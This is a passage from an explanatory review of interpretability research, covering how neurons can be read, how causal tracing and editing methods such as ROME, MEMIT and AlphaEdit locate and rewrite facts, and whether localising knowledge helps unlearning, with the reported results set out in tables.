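Researchers turned to such decompositions because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata (2026) disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also reports that changes to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

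Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles in language models have one main function, though he calls his essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports part of this hypothesis with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its specialised MLP blocks. Keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the loss by 2.9%.

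In November, Anthropic published related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, though it looks like a mixture if one considers only what activates it. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

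Explaining a circuit for one task does not amount to understanding the whole model. *Media Monitor* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models is understood. Scale is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the user inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if every neuron had one clear job, explaining a single prediction would therefore involve more neurons in a larger model.

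### What each kind of account can do

| | Circuit for one task | Descriptions of a model's parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | One behaviour, on a few kinds of prompt | Any text, but usually one part at a time |
| How to check it | Ablate the rest of the model, then test predictions on new prompts | Test the description on new text; ablate parts in damaging combinations |
| Cost | About a day of a researcher's work for each sparse circuit, after the automated search | Automated work on thousands to billions of parts |
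| What it helps predict | How the behaviour will fail on related prompts | Which texts a change to one part will affect |

The modular addition study is convincing because its model does only one task, so the same account explains the behaviour and describes the parts. In a language model, a good description of every neuron would still not explain how 150 parts together produce "her", and a circuit for that sentence would not show what else those parts do.

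Global descriptions are easier to check in one respect, because researchers don't have to choose a counterfactual that partly defines the answer. They can test on any text whether a neuron fires when its description implies it should. But this check is less demanding, because a description can be right about when a neuron fires without explaining why. Nobody has used such descriptions to predict a surprising failure as specific as the one with long lists.

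They are more directly useful for choosing what to monitor or change. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of full understanding towards safety uses like these.

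Braun and colleagues tried the most direct use, changing a model by hand. They picked a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed what it writes so that the model would predict a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, with some effect on other text. They also trained a LoRA, a small add-on to the same weight matrix, to do the same thing. With 10 training examples, the LoRA did less damage than the manual edit to the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did less damage in both places. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents exclusively for them, so this was a favourable case for editing by hand.

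## Does knowing where a fact is stored help to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested facts one at a time and found that a fact's apparent location is almost no help in predicting where an edit will succeed. Most research on editing concerns facts, such as the sport that Michael Jordan plays. The leading methods look for the layers that hold facts, then change the weights there. Because these edits often work, the methods had seemed to find the right layers.

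### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs, shown here with an example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store the activations. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
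3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run and let the later layers compute from there.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. The method is activation patching with noise in place of a counterfactual sentence, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. It is also a kind of output tracing, which scores each part of the model only by its effect on the final answer.

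Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

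### Rewriting one entry in a memory

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed the editing method ROME, which changes the second of the two matrices in a single MLP block. ROME treats this matrix, W, as a memory. The vector that enters W is a key that identifies the subject, and the vector that comes out is a value that carries what the block adds about the subject. Changing Michael Jordan's sport to golf takes three steps:

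1. Find his key, k, by averaging the vector that enters W at the last token of "Michael Jordan" over a few dozen random opening phrases.
2. Search for a value, v, that makes the model predict "golf" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Michael Jordan is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that k now retrieves v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

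C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys of other text. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia. It steers the edit away from directions that are common among other keys.

For example, suppose the memory holds two athletes, and each value has two entries, the first for basketball and the second for golf. Jordan's key is (1, 0) and LeBron James's is (1, 1). Both should retrieve (1, 0), so W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The new value for Jordan is v = (0, 1), so v − Wk = (−1, 1).

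- **Ignoring C,** u is simply (1, 0), and the new W has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Jordan's key retrieves golf, but so does James's.
- **Using C,** the two keys give a C with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so u = (1, −1). The new W has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). Jordan's key retrieves (0, 1), golf, and James's still retrieves (1, 0), basketball.

The second edit leaves James unchanged because u is at right angles to his key. A third basketball player with the key (1, 0.5), whom C did not include, would go from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to golf. Including him in C would only spread the damage between him and James, since no direction in two dimensions is at right angles to both their keys. Real keys have thousands of entries, but a real layer also has to handle far more than three subjects.

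Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases with a rephrased prompt. For similar subjects, whose facts should not change, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three measures.

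Among the layers tested, ROME edits generalised best around layer 18, within the middle range that tracing had picked out. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents this as evidence that tracing had found where the model stores facts. However, the agreement was between averages over many facts.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to make many at once:

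change to W = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of R are the differences between the wanted and current values. C₀ is a weighted version of ROME's C. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers chosen by causal tracing (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J), and each contributes a roughly equal share. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the facts, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one after another.

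*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added a step to protect other facts. It multiplies the change by a matrix P, which removes any part of the change that would act on a protected key. If K₀ contains the protected keys, then PK₀ = 0, and the edited matrix gives the same values for them as before. In the tiny example, protecting James leaves only the direction (1, −1), and protecting the third player as well leaves no room for an edit. In a real model, few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit works in those that 100,000 facts from Wikipedia hardly use, which makes the protection approximate.

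After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. In GPT-J, MEMIT already scored 98.6%, so AlphaEdit could improve little on this measure, though it did less damage to answers about similar subjects.

### The test on individual facts

Tracing often places a fact outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. If it places a fact in layer 17, does an edit at layer 17 work better for that fact? To find out, Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by the

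rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before it) / (1 − p before it)

where p is the probability of the new answer. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains (R²). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the variation explained by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

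The 94.7% presumably reflects mostly ROME's failure at the last layer, since its average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. With nearly all the other edits succeeding, tracing had little left to explain. But tracing also added little on rephrased prompts, where the layer left much more of the variation unexplained. The layer alone explained only 27.9%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

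Tracing might still predict the success of other kinds of edit, so Hase and colleagues tested five editing aims and four editing methods. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and shows how much more of the variation in edit success, in percentage points, tracing explained beyond the choice of layer.

| Aim of the edit | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
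| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection: answer "Sweden" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal: give the answer the model gives under noise | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure: make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification: make "Spain" more probable | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing: answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

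Fact Forcing is a partial exception, and only with fine-tuning. It copies causal tracing's set-up of trying to recover the right answer from a noisy subject, and it has little practical use. Even for Fact Forcing, editing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Fact erasure is the closest of the five to unlearning, and tracing added at most 0.3 points to it.

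The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a version of tracing that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. All these experiments used short prompts about simple facts.

### Why might the location matter so little?

One explanation is that tracing finds where information passes through the model, which need not be where it is easiest to overwrite. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer after the later layers have acted on it, and it can find one at any layer whose output those layers still use. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 models the new information appears mainly at the layer ROME edited, and later attention heads carry it to the last token. This would also explain why ROME fails at the last layer, where no later head can move the information from the subject to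 the end of the prompt. Location might matter more for edits aimed at the fact-lookup stage, the earlier layers that add a subject's attributes to its internal representation.

A fact may also be stored redundantly, making several layers reasonable targets for editing. Hase and colleagues tested this on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points for ROME, which suggests that redundancy is not the whole explanation. However, they used tracing to choose these facts, and nobody knows where GPT-J really stores them.

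Finally, other layers can outweigh the traced one. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so one strong edit can override what five or ten other layers contribute. For the same reason, weakening "Spain" at the traced layer may achieve little if later layers supply it again, as the backup name movers did with "Mary". Hase and colleagues favour the idea that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. They admit this is puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it.

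### What a successful edit proves

If edits work at layers that tracing did not single out, a successful edit is weak evidence that a localisation is right. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how misleading such evidence can be. Wang and Veitch picked the 16 attention heads (out of 1,024) in Alpaca-7B whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector to the outputs of these heads made the model more truthful, and worked far better than the same edit at random heads.

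The advantage disappeared when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits at random sets were often as good as those at the chosen heads, and about as good as training across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the full training, and none of these five had been good at separating true answers from false ones. The experiment covers only one model, and a general tendency like truthfulness may be easier than a specific fact to change from anywhere in the model. Still, a successful edit is evidence for a particular location only if equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail.

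### Choosing a layer in practice

Tracing can still help to choose one layer for a whole model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a variant of ROME to try every layer for every fact in five datasets, and compared the best layer for each fact with a single fixed layer for all facts. On CounterFact, choosing the best layer for each fact gave 100% accuracy in all three models tested. The best fixed layer gave 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama 2 7B and 100% in Gemma 3 12B, so knowing the best layer for each fact would have added at most 1.3 percentage points. The largest gaps were on a dataset of biographies, at 6 to 8 percentage points.

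The best layer to edit depended much more on the model than on the dataset. Layers chosen by averaged tracing were better than random ones, but usually not the best. Datta and colleagues' method compares the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, it beat tracing by an average of only 1.9% on a combined score, but it was also much faster.

Even averaged tracing is not always a good guide. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between the layers' tracing scores and their editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. For a single fact, the traced layer can also change with the prompt's wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three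 prompts was used.

Editing studies therefore vary in whether they use tracing. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, still chooses its layers by causal tracing, whereas *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME at a software library's default layer without tracing. The choice of layer can make little difference. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time at traced layers and 94.8% at the last three layers, though the traced layers did better on one stricter test of generalisation.

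### Edits in compact models

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments and extended them to five compact models, with 2,000 CounterFact edits in each. The table shows how often the new answer was more probable than the old one, and how often the model still favoured the right answer for similar subjects.

| Model | New answer ahead: before → after | Similar subjects right: before → after |
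| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.3% → 91.7% | 85.1% → 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% → 97.5% | 87.1% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.7% → 99.8% | 84.0% → 80.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.8% → 45.3% | 86.1% → 55.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.4% → 48.9% | 54.5% → 49.7% |

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about editing because the test may not have worked. Phi-3's scores were close to 50% before any edit, and it rated "Paris" and "Berlin" about equally likely in a simple check. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for this. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this caused the failure, but did not confirm it. They didn't test other editing methods or layers on these five models, so the results can't show whether AlphaEdit's advantage or its choice of layers carries over.

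An edited model can also score well and still be seriously damaged. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models often wrote incoherent text, though they could not rule out a fault in the published code as the cause. After 5,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one only about half the time in all four models they tested with that many edits. In GPT-J, that share rose back to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if damage accumulates with each edit.

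A model that gives the new answer may still fail to draw the right conclusions from it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods as the number of edits grew from 1 to 100. On one group of facts, ROME's success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.06, while AlphaEdit's only fell from 0.86 to 0.84. But neither method scored above 0.17 on portability, which tests whether an edit carries over to related questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also cites 2025 work by Yang and colleagues, in which edits that succeeded on the original prompt did worse on natural questions and in freely written answers.

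Ngugi (2025), in *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, does credit localisation with a large benefit. He located ten weight matrices in Phi-3-mini, a compact model, that seemed responsible for its knowledge that Meta AI developed the software library PyTorch. He trained small add-ons for those matrices, first to make the model answer that it was not sure, then to make it answer "Google". The model gave the new answer 98.5% of the time and still got 72% of unrelated facts right, compared with about 40% and 20% after two kinds of direct fine-tuning.

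These figures come from a single edited fact. The 200 test questions were 20 paraphrases repeated ten times, and the training used the same 20. Both direct methods scored 0% on the new answer, so they were weak baselines, and the two-stage training, rather than the choice of location, could account for the improvement. Ngugi does not report running the same two stages at other locations, which would be needed to show that localisation helped.

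## Does restricting unlearning to a located mechanism remove knowledge better?

Training only the layers that look up a fact seems to remove it more thoroughly than training the components that tracing identifies. It is less certain whether this works better than training random weights or all of them. In one experiment, the researchers knew exactly which weights had stored the knowledge, and unlearning at those weights worked no better than unlearning at others.

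### The training losses

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to minimize

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets its weight. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the forget losses into three families. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the answer it should forget.

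**Gradient ascent** is ordinary training in reverse, so it minimizes log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Because log p has no lower limit, training keeps pushing p down even after the model has almost stopped giving the answer, and this can damage other abilities. For example, cutting p from 0.01 to 0.0001 still lowers the loss by 4.6. One remedy is to minimize −log(1 − p) instead, which falls by only 0.01 for the same cut. Another is to give less weight to tokens that the model already considers unlikely.

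**Preference-style losses** compare the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and trains the model to favour, for example, "I don't know" over the original answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) needs only the original answer. Its loss can be written as

(2/β) × log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

where p_ref is the frozen copy's probability for the answer and β is a constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and the pressure to lower p weakens along the way. With β = 0.5, the pressure has dropped to 18% of its initial strength by the time p is 1% of p_ref.

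**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** trains on a model's activations instead of its answers. It minimizes the average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set, where h is the activation after one chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction and c is a constant. Later layers then receive activations that have little to do with the text.

A low forget loss does not prove the knowledge is gone. Training can lower p by disrupting only the later steps that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, while earlier layers still add "basketball" to the representation of Michael Jordan's name. A differently worded question or some retraining may then recover the fact.

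In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located vectors that encode particular concepts in the weights of two open models. They found that existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while directly deleting them removed the associated knowledge.

### Training only the fact-lookup layers

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, suspected that output tracing makes this problem worse. Output-tracing methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the answer, so they may favour later components that many facts share. Training those components could suppress an answer without removing the underlying information.

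The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and two sets of facts. One set gives the sport of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The other contains the CounterFact facts for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 50%.

To find the fact-lookup stage for athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they chose the MLP blocks in those layers. They left out attention heads, although some heads after layer 2 also affected the representation of the sport.

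Probes of this kind need a few fixed categories, which CounterFact does not have, so Guo and colleagues instead ran path patching twice on its facts. In the first round, they found the heads and MLP blocks that directly affect the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. In the second, they found the earlier MLP blocks that act through those components, and they counted every block that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02 as part of the lookup stage.

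They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts, with retain losses on other facts and on general text. The parts chosen by fact lookup, by output tracing and at random had the same number of parameters. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the MLP blocks and, separately, the whole model. The table shows the results of unlearning the sport of every basketball player. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions.

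| Weights trained | "Basketball" on the original prompt | Other facts right | "Basketball" in multiple choice | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
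| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

The danger is clearest with attribution patching, where the model never answered "basketball" on the original prompt but still picked it in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Random selection is a poor comparison here because it hardly unlearned anything. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fact lookup, causal tracing and unrestricted training, but reused the causal-tracing settings for random components.

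The 11.0% for fact lookup is below the 25% expected if the model had lost the knowledge and were guessing among the four sports. The model may instead have learned to avoid answering "basketball", which is an easy way to meet the unlearning objective when the forget set contains every basketball player.

The editing experiments are more convincing because their forget sets mixed athletes from all three sports, so a model could not succeed just by avoiding one word. Guo and colleagues assigned a new sport to 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. Only the edits to the fact-lookup blocks carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer over 40% more often than edits at other locations. On CounterFact, editing the fact-lookup blocks again did best in multiple choice and caused slightly fewer unwanted changes to similar facts. When the edit changed the sport of every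 player of one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well.

For the relearning test, they retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The models edited at causal-tracing locations recovered up to 63% of the original answers, and those edited at the fact-lookup blocks recovered about 20%. But models edited without restriction, in all MLP blocks, or at either kind of random selection were "competitive" with those edited at the fact-lookup blocks. The test was also informative only for this task. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%. When the forget set was a whole sport, every model relearned everything, because half the players are enough to teach the answer for the rest.

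Probes gave a similar result. After edits at output-tracing locations, a probe could read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, while fact-lookup edits left the least trace of it. Part of this difference is unavoidable because training only late layers cannot change what the early ones compute. The difference still matters if the concern is recovery of the knowledge, but it is not independent evidence that the lookup stage is the right target. In Gemma-2-9B, unrestricted training did about as well as fact lookup on this test too.

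The selected weights partly support the explanation that output tracing favours the later steps. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the MLP blocks that extract answers and 9% of those in the lookup blocks. Causal tracing was more balanced, selecting 30% and 36%.

### Unlearning at a known location

Lee and colleagues asked whether perfect localisation would improve unlearning. They used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and made 10% of it the forget set. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. They selected individual value vectors rather than whole MLP blocks. A value vector is what a single MLP neuron writes to the residual stream.

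Any unlearning method can remove more knowledge by doing more damage to the model, so comparing two methods at one arbitrary point is misleading. Lee and colleagues blended the weights of each unlearned model with those of the original in 21 proportions and plotted forgetting against retention. They measured both with extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete once it is given the beginning. If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.7. The area under the curve is larger when a method removes more of the targeted knowledge and preserves more of the rest.

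They first tried three published methods for choosing the most relevant 10% of value vectors, then applied NPO. Choosing vectors at random did better than all three, with an area of 0.529 in Llama (compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods) and 0.582 in OLMo2 (compared with 0.508 to 0.542). In a follow-up with 5% of the vectors, or with RMU instead of NPO, one of the three methods, WAGLE, slightly beat random choice on this measure but did worse on a second one.

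This might only mean that the methods chose the wrong vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore decided for themselves where to store the knowledge:

1. Train the whole model on the retain set only.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over five runs.

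| Forget loss | Llama, same vectors | Llama, different vectors | OLMo2, same vectors | OLMo2, different vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

No difference is larger than 0.007, and none is statistically significant. Five runs cannot rule out a tiny benefit, but one that small would hardly justify the effort of localisation.

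In case these losses were too indirect to take advantage of the right location, Lee and colleagues also trained every MLP block to reproduce its output from the model in step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Other value vectors could match those outputs about as closely as the ones that stored the knowledge. All the value vectors in a layer add to the same residual stream, so changing one can presumably cancel what another contributes.

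### Do the two studies conflict?

Guo and colleagues found that output tracing, an attribution method, was often no better than training the whole model. Lee and colleagues similarly found that published localisation methods were no better than chance.

The two studies used different comparisons to test the value of a correct location. Lee and colleagues scattered both the right and the wrong vectors across the whole model, so both sets included neurons from early and late layers. Guo and colleagues compared an early stage of recall with selections that included more of the later stage. It is possible that the stage matters but the choice of neurons within a stage does not.

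The two studies also used different tests. Lee and colleagues measured extraction strength, which shows whether a model can still produce the original answer to the original question. Guo and colleagues also found little difference between locations in the editing tasks when they used the original prompts. The advantage they found for targeting fact lookup appeared in multiple-choice, relearning and probing tests, none of which Lee and colleagues used.

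The studies also differed in how the models had learned the knowledge to be removed. The models learned the athletes' sports during ordinary pretraining, but learned about the invented authors in a short extra round of training that updated only scattered neurons. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models trained in the usual way. Both studies chose locations only within MLP blocks, where localisation may look most useful.

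The most useful missing experiment is a relearning test on Lee and colleagues' models. If training the wrong vectors only cancels the knowledge, the models should relearn it faster than after training the right ones. *LACUNA* (2026) extends the idea of a known storage location to individual parameters.

Current evidence is fairly good that unlearning removes knowledge better when restricted to fact-lookup layers than when restricted to the components identified by tracing. The evidence that it also works better than unrestricted training comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the relearning results give little support.

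### When the same parts serve both purposes

Even a correct location may contain weights that other abilities need. This overlap in internal structure between the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep is called entanglement. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the parts of a model that both kinds of knowledge use from those needed only for the forget set.

The CLUE method uses Edge Pruning to find one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set. It then tests whether each part of a circuit needs all of its inputs (an AND gate) or just one of them (an OR gate), and writes both circuits as a logical formula. A solver searches for parts to switch off so that the forget circuit fails and the retain circuit still works.

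Suppose the retain circuit needs parts B and C. If the forget circuit needs both A and B, switching off A is enough, and B can stay. If the forget circuit can work with either A or B, both must be switched off, but the retain circuit needs B. In this second case, CLUE labels A a forget neuron and B a conflict neuron. Its "neurons" are whole MLP blocks and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads. Training first changes the forget neurons with the forget loss alone, then the conflict neurons with both the forget and retain losses.

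One test used Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The forget set came from the cybersecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The retain set was SST-2, in which the model judges whether a text is positive or negative. The first three methods in the table train all the weights, and the others use some form of localisation.

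| Method | Parameters changed | WMDP answers wrong | SST-2 right | Seven other benchmarks, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 44.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 66.5% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| NPO | 100% | 65.4% | 24.7% | 33.6% |
| Preference optimization | 100% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| MEMIT | 76% | 67.3% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| PCGU | 87% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 36.2% |
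| DEPN | 79% | 70.2% | 73.1% | 37.9% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 73.3% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE had the best scores in this test and in most of the others, but the model still lost more than a third of its score on the seven other benchmarks. The rise on SST-2, from 72.7% to 91.0%, comes from training on that task and is not evidence that the model kept its general abilities.

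CLUE also did not find a small mechanism to cut out. Only 3.7% of the parts were forget neurons, and 44.2% were conflict neurons. Whole components may be too coarse for this purpose, as Li and Subramani's low specificity gaps also suggest. When Chen and colleagues let the second stage train all the weights instead of only the conflict neurons, SST-2 accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points and the score on other benchmarks by 5.3. Restricting the training helped, but their main comparison lacks a random selection of the same size and a relearning test.

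Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, work at a finer scale. Their method, LOCUS, has three stages:

1. **Where:** Pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patch activations in both directions. Keep the 20% of layers with the largest effects, then do the same for the blocks and weight matrices inside them. Mark the 1% of weights in the remaining matrices that seem most important.
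2. **What:** Find the directions in each matrix's input that best separate hazardous questions from harmless ones, and remove the part they share with ordinary text. Then make the matrix respond less to the remaining directions.
3. **How:** Train the marked weights for 100 steps with a forget loss. Before each step, remove the part of the gradient that would most affect performance on retained data.

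For a single direction q of length 1, the second stage replaces a matrix W with W(I − λqqᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the change. At λ = 1, this removes the input's component along q before W is applied and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

Das and Roy tested LOCUS on three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen3-8B, which scored 62.1% on WMDP and 64.8% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. The last two columns come from a relearning test in which they fine-tuned each model on 100 biology questions.

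| Method | WMDP accuracy | General ability kept | Biology after 25 steps | Biology after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 39.8% | 87.4% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| Representation-based | 42.9% | 94.0% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

LOCUS removed about as much knowledge as the other methods and did less damage. It delayed relearning but did not prevent it, since 100 relearning steps restored most of the lost accuracy. The removal was also selective, as unlearning biology left the cybersecurity and chemistry scores within 0.6 points of the original.

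Gradient ascent's reported average for general ability, 87.4%, cannot be right, because the method kept between 83% and 86% of the original score on each of four benchmarks and even less on the fifth. The error overstates gradient ascent's performance, so LOCUS would probably still lead after a correction.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Das and Roy found that location mattered. Changing a few located matrices reduced WMDP accuracy more than changing the same number of random ones. Replacing the located parts with non-specific ones worsened the balance between forgetting and retention more than removing either of the other stages did. As in Guo and colleagues' experiments, the alternatives could lie in entirely different layers. The relearning tests compared the whole method with simpler ones, so they don't show how much of the delay in relearning is due to location. Measuring that would require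 running the same test on a version of LOCUS with random locations.

### Removing a behaviour

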